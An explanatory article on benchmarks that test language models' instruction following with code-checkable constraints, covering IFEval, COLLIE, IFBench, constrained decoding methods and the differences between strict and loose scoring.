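# Testing instruction following with constraints that code can check

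## What is a code-checked test of instruction following?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program trained on a very large body of text. It takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces another in reply, called the response. People use these models mostly by telling them in plain words what to do, so researchers want to know how faithfully a model does what the prompt tells it, an ability they call instruction following. A code-checked test measures part of that ability, using only rules that a short program can check against the response, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on capital letters.

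A prompt might ask for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. The request, or the task the user wants done, is to write the post, and the 400-word minimum is a constraint, a rule that the response must satisfy. A small program called a checker counts the words in the response and returns pass if there are at least 400 and fail otherwise, so nobody has to read the post.

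The sleep prompt comes from IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval), a 2023 test that much later work builds on. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express the general scheme in symbols in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. A model F takes a prompt x and returns a response y = F(x). The prompt contains a set of constraints C = {c₁, c₂, …, cₘ}, and the scorer checks whether y satisfies each of them. In the sleep prompt, m is 1 and c₁ is the word-count constraint. The request itself is not in C, so the score doesn't measure how well the response fulfills it.

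### Why grade with code

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* because they saw problems with the usual ways of grading responses. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a different group of readers may give different scores. Grading with a second language model, called a model judge, is cheaper, but the scores then depend on the judge's accuracy, which nobody can guarantee. Many instructions also lack a clear standard, such as Zhou and colleagues' example, "write with a funny tone". Careful readers can disagree about whether a text is funny without any of them being wrong.

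Developers also withdraw models that tests use as judges. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) compares models on seven tests, four of which need a model judge. Three of those four originally used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The paper therefore uses a newer judge, and readers cannot safely compare its scores with those in the original publications. It also excludes responses for which the judge gave no readable verdict in three attempts. IFEval and the other two code-checked tests did not have these problems, because their official scripts still run.

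Zhou and colleagues use only instructions that code can check. They define a "verifiable instruction" as an atomic instruction, one that makes a single demand, for which a "simple, interpretable, and deterministic program" can verify compliance. Deterministic means that the same response always gets the same verdict. Many later papers use the term "verifiable constraints" instead, which usefully separates the rule from the request. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, including word counts, forbidden words and letter case.

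The same paper concedes that "very few instructions are 100% verifiable objectively and automatically". Suppose a prompt tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model ends with that sentence in bold. A reader would say that the model complied. But bold type appears in the raw text as pairs of asterisks, so a program that compares the strings character by character would fail the response. Zhou and colleagues wrote checkers that allow for common variations like this and added a second, more lenient score. These changes only partly solve the problem, because a deterministic program repeats any remaining error every time it checks the same response.

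### How Google built the 541 prompts

A simple way to make such a test is to add constraints to the end of a basic request, such as "write an essay". Zhou and colleagues noted that randomly chosen constraints can conflict, as when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words. They also noted that if every prompt states its word limit in the same phrase, a good score may mean only that the model can follow a limit phrased that way.

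They therefore worked in four steps. First, they added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt. Next, they used few-shot prompting, which means showing a language model a few worked examples and letting it continue the pattern, to find illogical prompts, which they removed. They then used few-shot prompting again to reword the remaining prompts. Finally, they reviewed the reworded prompts one by one and corrected them by hand.

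In the finished set, the ban on commas appears as "refrain from using commas", "without using any commas" and "Commas are not allowed in the song". The numbers in the constraints also vary. One prompt requires a blog post about a trip to Japan to be less than 300 words, and another requires an essay on Sunni and Shi'a Muslims to be at least 1,200.

IFEval's 541 prompts contain 834 constraints, or about one and a half per prompt, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). Most of the prompts are short. The *IFEval* documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, gives a mean length of 211 characters. Dong and colleagues found that one prompt still contradicted itself after the hand editing, requiring the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas.

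Because each constraint is a type plus a few settings, researchers can also turn a few prompts into many with little work. Dong and colleagues had a language model turn 48 IFEval prompts with word-count rules into templates. A program then filled in each template with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, paired with each of "at least", "at most" and "around". This produced 10,944 prompts, and the checker needed only new settings for each one.

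### One prompt and its three checkers

The first prompt in IFEval asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words. The summary must contain no commas and have at least three highlighted sections with titles in markdown, a plain-text format that marks emphasis with asterisks around a phrase.

EvalScope's documentation includes the stored record for this prompt. The record contains the prompt's text, the names of three checkers, and the settings for each. Its "target" field, which would hold the right answer in a test that had one, is empty.

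| Constraint | Stored setting | What the checker does | What can pass all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | none | Searches the response for a comma | Sentences run together without punctuation |
| At least three highlighted sections | 3 | Counts stretches of text between asterisks | Three single words in asterisks and no sections |
| 300 words or more | "at least", 300 | Counts the words in the response | Padding and repetition |

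The highlight checker departs furthest from the wording of the prompt. It counts closed pairs of asterisks with something between them, whether or not that is the title of a section. In one of the test cases that Google Research published with the code, a text meets a requirement of two highlights because the word "hello" appears once between single asterisks and once between double asterisks. In another, a text fails because only one of its four lines that open with an asterisk also closes with one.

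Each checker returns true or false. The *IFEval* page of Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's library of tests, uses the same prompt as an example and shows three trues for a response that meets all three constraints. If one is false, the response fails the prompt as a whole, though a separate score still counts the other two constraints.

These checks don't measure whether the summary is accurate. Google Research's instructions for running the *IFEval* scorer call for a file with only the prompt and the response for each case, so the scorer doesn't use the Wikipedia article. A response could put Raymond in the wrong century and still pass. A response that isn't a summary could pass too, such as the word "count" written 300 times with three of the copies each between asterisks. *LIFT* (2026), which presents a newer test that includes constraints on content, points out that neither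 IFEval nor its successor IFBench scores the main task.

Actual responses can show a milder form of the problem. *IFEval labeled*, a dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, includes an answer to the Raymond prompt that opens by running his dates into his parentage: "from 1152 to 1187 he was the son of Raymond II". The opening omits full stops as well as commas. The heading that follows, "Early Life", is in asterisks, so it counts toward the three highlights. The paragraph needs editing, but it breaks none of the rules that the code checks.

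Zhou and colleagues probably could not have closed this gap without giving up what they wanted from the method. Grading the summary itself would require a person to read it or a model to compare it with the article, and either would bring back the costs and doubts that led them to use code. A high IFEval score is evidence that a model follows stated rules of form, but it is not evidence that the model summarizes well.

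### Who uses these tests now

Developers quote IFEval scores when they release a model. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centric model, gives IFEval scores from the official program. The report uses model judges for several tests of mathematics and general knowledge, because exact matching would miss correct answers that were worded differently. IFEval avoids this problem because it has no reference answers to match.

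Researchers also use the test to check whether a change made for another purpose has made a model worse at following instructions. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* studies methods that speed a model up by having it predict several tokens (the word fragments in which models write) at once. The paper trained versions of one model on the same examples and ran each on IFEval. The version that predicts one token at a time satisfied every constraint in 380 of the 541 prompts. Versions using two existing speed-up methods did so in 379 and 375, and ran 9 and 16 percent faster. The differences in score are small, and each figure comes from a single run.

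IFEval has little room left to rank strong models. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 satisfied every constraint exactly as written in 76.9 percent of prompts, while Google's smaller PaLM 2 S did so in 43.1 percent. Sarvam-105B-1711, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, reaches 96.5 percent on the same measure, averaged over four samples. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which collects scores from developers' own model descriptions, recorded that figure on November 20, 2026.

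IFBench, which Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, is harder than IFEval. Its 58 types of constraint were chosen to differ from those that models had already encountered in IFEval. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results with the cost and time of each run. On November 23, 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3, at its medium setting, ranked first on the firm's *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3 percent. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores can be much larger for small models. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B* report, on a model with about three billion parameters, gives scores of 82.3 on IFEval and 25.8 on IFBench.

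Checkers are now also used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes responses to many prompts, a checker scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Checkers work well for this because they are fast and cost almost nothing to run. Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain, a training set that uses checkers to provide the rewards.

Companies do the same with models for their own use. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that a company runs on its own machines for internal requests. Training sharply improved the model's score on the strict part of the company's in-house test of instruction following. The score rose less on the loose part, which covers things like tone, role and prohibitions that depend on meaning, none of which the checkers' reward trained directly.

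## Which constraints can code check, and how did the list grow?

Today's tests grew out of work on required words. Researchers forced a word to appear by changing the decoder, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, rather than by asking the model to include it.

### Forcing words into the output

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a decoder always takes the most probable token, its early choices can lead to a poor sentence. Many decoders therefore use beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial texts, or hypotheses, extends each by one token, and keeps the best k of the results. Beam search finds probable text but doesn't guarantee that any particular word will appear, so a software company that needs one official German term for each menu item in its manuals can't rely on it.

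Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, added the guarantee. Their method arranges the hypotheses in a grid. The column is the number of tokens written so far, and the row is the number of required tokens that the text already contains. Each cell holds up to k hypotheses. Suppose a sentence must contain "dog" and "red frisbee", and each word is a single token. That makes three required tokens, so the grid has rows 0 to 3. The decoder finds candidates for each cell in three ways:

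1. It generates. It takes a hypothesis from the same row, one column back, and adds a token to which the model gives a high probability. "A man" becomes "A man throws" and stays in row 0.
2. It starts a constraint. It takes a hypothesis from one row down and one column back, and adds the first token of a required word or phrase. "A man throws a" becomes "A man throws a red" and moves up to row 1.
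3. It continues a constraint. A hypothesis that is partway through a required phrase must take the next token of that phrase, so "A man throws a red" can only become "A man throws a red frisbee", in row 2.

The decoder then ranks the candidates by the model's probability and keeps the best k. A text can finish only in the top row, so every finished text contains every required word, though the model's probabilities still determine where the words go.

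Hokamp and Liu tried this on software texts from Autodesk, using a glossary that a program had extracted from earlier translations. Forcing translations to include the glossary's terms raised BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, by about 2 points for German and French and almost 14 for Portuguese.

The guarantee slows decoding, because with n required tokens the decoder maintains n + 1 rows of k hypotheses, so the work grows with n. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) instead kept a single beam of fixed size and divided its places among the rows. If a row had too few candidates, its spare places went to neighboring rows. This decoder took about 0.6 seconds per sentence however many words it had to include, roughly three times as long as decoding without constraints. It also put the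 words in sensible places, with positions that correlated at 0.82 with their positions in a human translation.

Both methods sort hypotheses by how many required tokens they contain, whichever tokens those are. A hypothesis that has used a common word therefore competes with one that has used a rare word, and it usually wins because common words have higher probabilities. The decoder tends to leave the rare words until the end. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, measured this bias on sentences about everyday scenes and found a correlation of −0.28 between a required word's frequency and its place in the order. Their remedy ranks each hypothesis h by

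ln P(h) − cost(h)

where P(h) is the model's probability for the text so far, and cost(h) estimates from word frequencies how improbable the missing words will be. A hypothesis that has already placed a rare word has a lower cost, which makes up for its lower probability. The correlation shrank to −0.06, and the decoder took about as long as before.

Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, had dealt with the same bias by grouping hypotheses according to which requirements they had met and taking the best from each group in turn. They also widened the range of constraints. A rule could now forbid a word or accept any of several forms, as in

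(dog ∨ dogs) ∧ (catch ∨ catches ∨ caught) ∧ ¬cat

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The method needs about as many calls to the model as ordinary beam search does. Unlike grid beam search, it treats a missing word as a penalty, so it can occasionally return a text that lacks one.

### From the decoder to the prompt

Lu and colleagues tested their decoder on CommonGen, a task that later work on constraints often uses. *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives a model three to five concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw. The model has to write a sentence that uses them all to describe an ordinary scene. One score, coverage, is the average percentage of the concepts that appear in the output. A program first reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "throws" counts as "throw".

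Human-written sentences reached 99.3 percent coverage. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reached 82.2 percent after training on the task, and NeuroLogic decoding raised this to 97.7 percent. Even without that training, the same decoder raised GPT-2's coverage from 8.3 percent to 96.0 percent.

Coverage doesn't measure whether the sentence makes sense. A sentence in which a dog throws a frisbee and then catches it would have full coverage. One system in Lin and colleagues' comparison covered 94.5 percent of the concepts, close to the 95.3 percent covered by the best model, T5-Large. But when five graduate students compared sentences from six systems for plausibility, they ranked that system's sentence first in only 3.2 percent of cases, compared with 26.8 percent for T5-Large. IFEval's checkers also don't measure whether a response makes sense.

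Most of the models in these experiments had first been trained on thousands of CommonGen examples. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) instead tested models with no training on the task, giving them the concepts as part of an instruction in an ordinary prompt.

This removed the guarantee that the output would contain the required words. As Papay and Klinger point out, prompting depends on how well the model understands the instruction, so it suits cases where an occasional failure is acceptable. Because a prompted model can leave a word out, the share of its responses that contain the word measures how the model behaves. The same check on the output of grid beam search would not measure the model, because the decoder puts the words there.

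In exchange, researchers could use any rule they could put into words. The decoders described above handle words that must or must not appear. Adding a new kind of rule, such as one on the number of sentences, would require new programming, whereas a prompt needs only another phrase. A prompt also gives the model the constraint in advance, so the model can build a sentence around the required word. In Papay and Klinger's experiments, the prompt did not mention the words that the decoder was going to force in. Developers still restrict the decoder when output must fit an exact format. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes this option for the inputs a model sends to other software.

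### How COLLIE builds a constraint from a formula

Including required words soon became too easy a test. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, and most had little trouble writing a sentence that contained three given words. To produce harder constraints systematically, it introduced a small grammar, a set of rules for assembling constraints from parts.

Every constraint in COLLIE has a level, which is the unit the model must write, such as a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a longer passage. It also has one or more basic conditions, joined by "and" or "or". Each condition compares a target value with either a count or the text at a given position. For example, count(text, sentence, paragraph) gives the number of sentences in a paragraph, and pos(text, word, 3) gives the third word of a text. Negative numbers count from the end, so pos(text, word, −1) gives the last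 word.

One of the paper's examples asks for a paragraph of two sentences, the first ending in "math" and the second in "rock". With ξ standing for whatever the model writes, the grammar builds it up as follows:

1. The level is a paragraph: level(ξ) = paragraph.
2. The paragraph has two sentences: count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) = 2.
3. The first sentence is pos(ξ, sentence, 1). Its last word is pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 1), word, −1), and this must equal "math".
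4. In the same way, pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 2), word, −1) must equal "rock".
5. The symbol ∧ joins the four conditions, and all of them must hold.

The target values here are 2, "math" and "rock". Leaving them blank gives a constraint structure, which can produce many different constraints. COLLIE has 13 such structures. One program turns each formula into an English instruction, and another uses the formula to check the response, so the two should agree. A person can still write the wrong formula, though. In one example in the paper, the instruction asks for words of "less than six characters", but the formula allows six.

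A bad target value can make a constraint impossible or unnatural to satisfy. Yao and colleagues observe that no grammatical two-word sentence starts with "The". A sentence of 1,928 words is possible, but hardly anyone would write it. The researchers therefore took most targets from real text in Wikipedia, news articles and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. If a sentence in these sources has 82 characters, 82 can serve as a target, and at least one natural answer is known to exist. This method produced 2,080 constraints.

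In July 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 50.9 percent of the test's constraints. It always succeeded when it had to begin sentences with a given word, but only about half the time when it had to end them with one. Two years later, OpenAI reported scores of 99.0 percent for GPT-5 and 98.4 percent for o3, both of which reason at length before they answer. GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 65.8 percent.

### IFEval's 25 types

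COLLIE's grammar can produce endless combinations, but only of counts and positions. It has no rule for capital letters, the language of the response or data formats such as JSON. Zhou and colleagues, who published IFEval four months after COLLIE, instead listed constraint types by hand. They chose types that seemed easy to verify or common in real use, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Types |
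|---|---|
| Keywords | Include given words; use a word N times; avoid given words; use a letter N times |
| Language | Write the whole response in a named language |
| Length | N paragraphs; N words; N sentences; N paragraphs, one of which starts with a given word |
| Detectable content | Add a postscript; include N placeholders in square brackets |
| Detectable format | N bullet points; a title in double angle brackets; one of several fixed answers; N highlighted sections; N labeled sections; JSON |
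| Combination | Repeat the request before answering; give two responses separated by six asterisks |
| Change of case | All capitals; all lowercase; a set number of words in capitals |
| Start and end | End with a given phrase; put the response in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | No commas |

Several of these types tell the model to add a marker that people would rarely ask for. One requires a title inside double angle brackets, and another requires a line of three asterisks between paragraphs. The markers make checking easier, because a program can easily find a pair of brackets but cannot easily decide whether the first line of a response is a title. The word "detectable" in two of the group names reflects this choice.

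Zhou and colleagues wrote that others could expand the list "trivially", and suggested adding XML output and responses that mix two languages. Researchers later wrote longer lists, but completeness was not their main reason.

### How IFBench added 58 more

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80 percent on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and that the scores no longer showed how a model would handle an unfamiliar constraint. To test this, they needed constraint types that had not been used in training.

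The researchers collected some constraints by asking people outside the team which ones they had tried with language models. They wrote others themselves to cover basic skills, such as counting and copying. They then kept only the constraints that they could easily pair with a checking function in Python. This could exclude constraints that users cared about just because code could not easily check them.

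The requests are prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. These prompts were left out of the public release, so a model could not have seen them in training through the published data. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about program code, for example, makes no sense when the request is for a summary. The prompts were also checked for cases in which a model could satisfy either the request or the constraint but not both. The finished test has 300 prompts, each with one or two constraints.

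| Family | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 | Use at least N different coordinating conjunctions |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence exactly N words longer than the one before |
| Format | 14 | Nest parentheses and brackets at least five levels deep |
| Custom | 11 | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order, one per line |
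| Copy | 3 | Copy the words between two numbered positions in the prompt |

Unlike the constraints in the other families, the 11 types in the custom family are complete tasks and are not attached to a WildChat request. One is to list the European capitals north of 45 degrees latitude, sorted by latitude. The request and the constraint are hard to separate here, because a model that gets a latitude wrong will put the cities in the wrong order even if it follows the instruction to sort them. In the other families, the checker can ignore whether the response is true.

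Pyatkin and colleagues meant to keep the 29 constraint types in IFTrain, their training set, separate from the 58 in IFBench, the test, but the two lists overlap slightly. Both include the rule that a given keyword must be the m-th word of the n-th sentence, so a model trained on IFTrain has been trained on at least one rule that IFBench tests. Both lists also ask for palindromes, though in different numbers. IFBench has some overlap with IFEval too, since both tests include a type that requires one of several fixed answers.

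When the test came out, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored under 50 percent, far below the best scores of late 2026.

### Sorting the types by what the checker must do

The groups and families above sort constraints by subject, but sorting them by what the checker does is more useful for judging how far to trust its verdict. Roughly from most to least exact, a checker may match a string, count units, test a position, parse a format, compare the response with the prompt, or call an outside tool.

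Checking for a string, such as a comma, leaves the programmer the least to decide. For whole words, the programmer must decide whether "Dog" or "dogs" satisfies a rule that requires "dog". CommonGen's scorer accepts the plural, while a plain whole-word match would not. Either rule is easy to state and apply consistently.

A checker has to divide text into units before it can count them. "Well-known" may be one word or two, and a program that ends a sentence at every period will find two sentences in "Dr. Smith arrived". COLLIE uses a standard language toolkit to find sentences, and it specifies in its length instructions that spaces count as characters, which a reader might not assume. IFEval prescribes the divider between paragraphs, so its checker doesn't have to decide what counts as a paragraph.

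Errors in counting also cause errors in position. To find the fourth word of the third sentence, a checker must first find the third sentence, and it will pick the wrong one if it has split an earlier sentence in two. A single mistake near the start of a response can shift every later position.

Code can check some formats more exactly than others. A JSON parser, the program that reads JSON, either accepts a text or rejects it, so checking for valid JSON is more exact than counting sentences. Other formats depend on meaning. One type of constraint in IFBench requires each section to open with a thesis statement italicized in HTML, the language of web pages. Code can find the italics, but a reader has to judge whether the words inside them are a thesis. Another type requires capital letters on every "major word", and style guides disagree about which words are major.

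Code can easily compare a response with the prompt once it is clear which part of the prompt to use. One IFEval constraint asks the model to repeat the request, but the instruction to repeat it is also part of the prompt, so the wording needs a long parenthesis to exclude that instruction from the copy. IFBench has a harder constraint that requires the response to share a set percentage of its three-word sequences with a reference text, within two percentage points. The result depends on how the program splits both texts into words and which total it uses to calculate the percentage.

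The least exact checks need an outside tool that makes an estimate. To check which language a response is in, a checker uses a language identifier, which compares the response's letter patterns with those of known languages and returns the most likely match. It can be wrong when a text is short or mixes languages. Three of IFEval's 25 constraint types specify a language, including the two on capital and lowercase letters, which also require English.

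IFBench goes further in this direction, and these constraints are its most disputable. One requires the response to start with a verb, but "Book" may be a verb or a noun. Another requires words with odd and even numbers of syllables to alternate, but "every" can have two syllables or three. A third requires every N-th word to be French, but "table" is both a French and an English word. To count the names of different people, a program needs either a stored list of names or a tool that recognizes them, and both will miss some. Such a checker can still be deterministic, but its result depends on a guess about cases like these.

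Some recent methods generate the checkers automatically, so they don't need a fixed list. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the explicit rules from each training prompt and turn them into code. They use code only for rules such as length limits, counts, required or forbidden strings, and visible formatting. A model judge checks anything that depends on meaning. The list can now differ for every prompt, but most of the kinds of rule on it were already in IFEval in 2023.

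## What do strict and loose scoring count?

IFEval produces four scores from one set of responses. They differ in whether the scorer allows extra text and markup, such as an opening "Sure, here it is:", and in whether it counts constraints or whole prompts. Many papers report only one as the IFEval score, and which one they choose can change a model's reported score by more than ten points.

### The two formulas

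For the strict score, the scorer runs each checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it. For a response y and a constraint c:

strict(y, c) = true if the checker for c passes y, and false otherwise

Zhou and colleagues found that this rule failed some responses that a reader would accept, such as the email that ends with the required sentence about cake in bold. They therefore added a loose score:

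loose(y, c) = true if strict(Tₜ(y), c) is true for at least one t from 1 to 8

Each T is a transformation, a way of cleaning up the response before the checker sees it. There are three basic deletions: the asterisks that mark bold and italics, the first line, and the last line. The scorer can make or skip each deletion, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions:

1. the original response
2. without asterisks
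3. without the first line
4. without the last line
5. without the first and last lines
6. without asterisks or the first line
7. without asterisks or the last line
8. without asterisks, the first line or the last line

The original response is one of the eight versions, so any constraint that passes the strict check also passes the loose one. The loose score is therefore never lower than the strict score.

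The scoring code that Google Research released also fails any version that is empty. Deleting the first line of a one-line response leaves an empty text, which has no commas, no capital letters and fewer than 300 words. Without this check, every one-line response would pass rules that require any of these.

### Four scores from the same responses

Suppose a model answers four prompts with two constraints each.

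| Prompt | Constraint | Response | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email about a party | End with "P.S. I do like the cake" | Ends with "P.S. **I do like the cake**" | Fail | Pass |
| | No commas | Has none | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Facts about a port | Only JSON | Has the line "Sure, here it is:" above the JSON | Fail | Pass |
| | Use "harbor" at least twice | Uses it once | Fail | Fail |
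| 3. Letter to a customer | Fewer than 300 words | Has 310 words, 12 of them in the last line | Fail | Pass |
| | End with "Is there anything else I can help with?" | Ends with it | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Poem about rain | No capital letters | Has none | Pass | Pass |
| | Include "roof" | Includes it | Pass | Pass |

Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints that pass. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which every constraint passes.

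| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction level | 4 of 8 = 50% | 7 of 8 = 87.5% |
| Prompt level | 1 of 4 = 25% | 3 of 4 = 75% |

Deleting the asterisks lets the email pass, and deleting the first line lets the JSON pass. But deleting the last line also lets the letter pass, even though it is too long. A reader would probably pass prompts 1 and 4 and fail the other two, for a prompt-level score of 50 percent, halfway between the strict and loose scores.

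The differences were smaller in the results that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023.

| Model | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89 | 79.30 | 83.57 | 85.37 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07 | 46.95 | 55.76 | 59.11 |

GPT-4 passed 13 more of the 541 prompts under loose scoring than under strict scoring, and PaLM 2 S passed 21 more. For both models, switching between counting prompts and counting constraints changed the score more than switching between strict and loose scoring. Prompt-level accuracy is usually lower than constraint-level accuracy because missing one constraint fails the whole prompt, and it tends to drop as prompts have more constraints.

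Prompt-level and instruction-level scores can also show different amounts of improvement. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* compares its speed-up method, Dual-MTP, with ordinary prediction of one token at a time. Dual-MTP gained 2.22 points at prompt level but only 0.96 points at instruction level, passing 12 more prompts while satisfying 8 more constraints. This is possible because its remaining failures were concentrated in fewer prompts. The prompt-level score matters more to a user who needs every rule followed, while the instruction-level score is more useful to a researcher studying which rules a model breaks.

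Calculating the standard error also takes more care for instruction-level scores, because constraints in the same prompt are tested on the same response, and one bad response can fail more than one of them. Inspect Evals therefore groups constraints by prompt instead of treating all 834 as independent trials.

### How a prompt can pass when no version of the response does

The letter in prompt 3 passes the loose check although none of its eight versions satisfies both constraints. If its first line is the three-word "Dear Ms. Ortiz", any version that keeps the last line has at least 307 words, which is over the limit. Dropping the last line removes the required closing question. The letter passes because the scorer tests the word limit on one version and the closing question on another.

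For loose scoring, Google Research's code checks each constraint separately and counts it as passed if any of the eight versions of the response meets it. The code then checks whether every constraint in the prompt has passed. A comment in the code describes the loose result as an "upper bound".

A scorer could instead require a single version to satisfy every constraint. Prompt 3 would then fail, and prompt-level loose accuracy in the example would drop from 75 to 50 percent. A 310-word letter would still pass under this rule if length were the prompt's only constraint, because the shortened version would satisfy it.

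Whether loose scoring is too generous depends on the type of constraint. Deleting text can help a response that breaks a maximum, a ban or an exact count, but not one that has too few words. If a prompt bans commas and the response's only comma is in the last line, the response passes once that line is deleted. If a prompt requires exactly four bullet points and the response is a bare list of six, deleting the first and last lines leaves four.

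The allowance can also be much larger than ten words. The code splits the response at line breaks, and models normally write a paragraph without any, so a "line" may be a long paragraph. A response with three 150-word paragraphs would pass a 300-word limit, because deleting the first and last lines leaves only the middle paragraph. Zhou and colleagues warned that loose scoring could pass responses that break a word-count rule, and presented it as a complement to the strict score.

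Loose scoring can be too harsh as well. If a model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the same line as the JSON, deleting that line deletes the answer too. It also cannot rescue an answer that follows two lines of introduction. (Mistakes in the checkers themselves affect both scores.)

### When the strict verdict is the right one

Loose scoring is easiest to justify when a person will read the response. Someone who asks a chatbot for an email can ignore a friendly opening line and won't mind bold type.

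*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response with correct JSON after the words "Sure, here is the answer:", which fails the strict check but passes the loose one. If a company sends responses to a JSON parser without first deleting opening lines, the parser will reject this one, so the strict score is a better guide to how often the company's software would work.

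Loose scoring sometimes deletes text that the user has prohibited. One IFEval constraint requires the response to end with a given phrase and includes the instruction "No other words should follow this phrase". A model that follows the phrase with "Hope it helps." on a new line has disobeyed, but the loose scorer deletes that line and passes the response. Another constraint asks the model to repeat the request and say nothing before it, and the loose scorer deletes the opening remark that this instruction forbids.

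*Thinking Inertia* (2026) measures this kind of disobedience directly by testing whether models stop writing out their reasoning when told to give only an answer. A response counts as compliant only if a program can read the answer and there is no substantive text outside the markup meant to enclose it. Text after the answer also counts as a failure. Loose scoring would make little sense here because it could delete the sentence that the test is meant to detect.

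### Which scores do developers and researchers report?

There is no standard choice between strict and loose accuracy. Pyatkin and colleagues generally report prompt-level loose accuracy for IFBench, but they use strict accuracy to compare two training methods. Liquid AI's *IFBench* page also reports prompt-level loose accuracy, so that a correct answer doesn't fail because of "a harmless wrapper". The company collects five responses to each of the 300 prompts and publishes the share of all 1,500 that pass.

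Others prefer the strict score. EvalScope treats prompt-level strict accuracy as its main IFEval result, and Weng and colleagues report it for both IFEval and IFBench. Their IFBench figures are therefore not directly comparable with Liquid AI's. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on the Jais 2 family of Arabic-centric models, uses both strict and loose scoring at the prompt and instruction levels.

Inspect Evals and Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) average all four scores into one. The average in the example above, 59.4 percent, is hard to interpret because it isn't a percentage of either prompts or constraints. A model could also raise it by satisfying more constraints without fully satisfying any more prompts.

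The choice between strict and loose can reverse a ranking. Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CAPITU*, tested 18 models on Brazilian Portuguese prompts about literature, using only constraints that code can check. The loose scores in this test were between 0 and 10.5 points higher than the strict ones. These four models show the effect at prompt level, on 200 prompts:

| Model | Strict | Loose |
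|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.5 | 84.0 |

GPT-5.2 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 under strict scoring but lower under loose scoring. The choice of score also affects one of the paper's conclusions. Most of its authors work at Maritaca AI, which makes Sabiazinho-4, a model specialized in Portuguese. They cite the model's one-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the strict score as a sign that specialization helps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads it by six points on the loose score.

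Bonás and colleagues included the loose score partly because some models put a markdown heading above an otherwise compliant answer. Claude's larger gains may come from these headings, but some may come from responses that broke a rule in another way and pass only because of the deletions. Finding out would require reading the 14 responses on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's strict and loose verdicts differ.

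### Giving credit for part of an answer

IFEval's checkers mark each constraint as passed or failed, with no credit for coming close. If the limit is 300 words, a response of 301 words fails just as one of 3,000 words does. Instruction-level accuracy does give some credit to a response that meets one of its two constraints.

*MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual test, instead gives each instruction a score from 0 to 1. Its "loose" result is the average of these scores, and its "strict" result is the average after every score below 1 is changed to 0. With scores of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the loose result is 50 percent and the strict result is 25 percent. Neither involves deleting lines or asterisks, so the terms have different meanings here than in IFEval.

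The *instruction following* test in DataRobot's AI evaluation software passes a response if it meets at least half of its constraints. With strict checks, this rule would pass three of the four prompts in the example, including the email and the letter. That may be enough to spot a model that has stopped working properly, but it would be a poor test for output that must meet every constraint.

Partial credit has a clearer use in training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on checkable constraints using a reward that is a weighted sum over each response's constraints, so a response that satisfies three of five gets a higher reward than one that satisfies none. When they gave five existing models prompts with up to five constraints, the models satisfied every constraint in only 6 to 26 percent of responses. An all-or-nothing reward would have treated all the other responses as equally bad,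 giving a model little information about how to improve.

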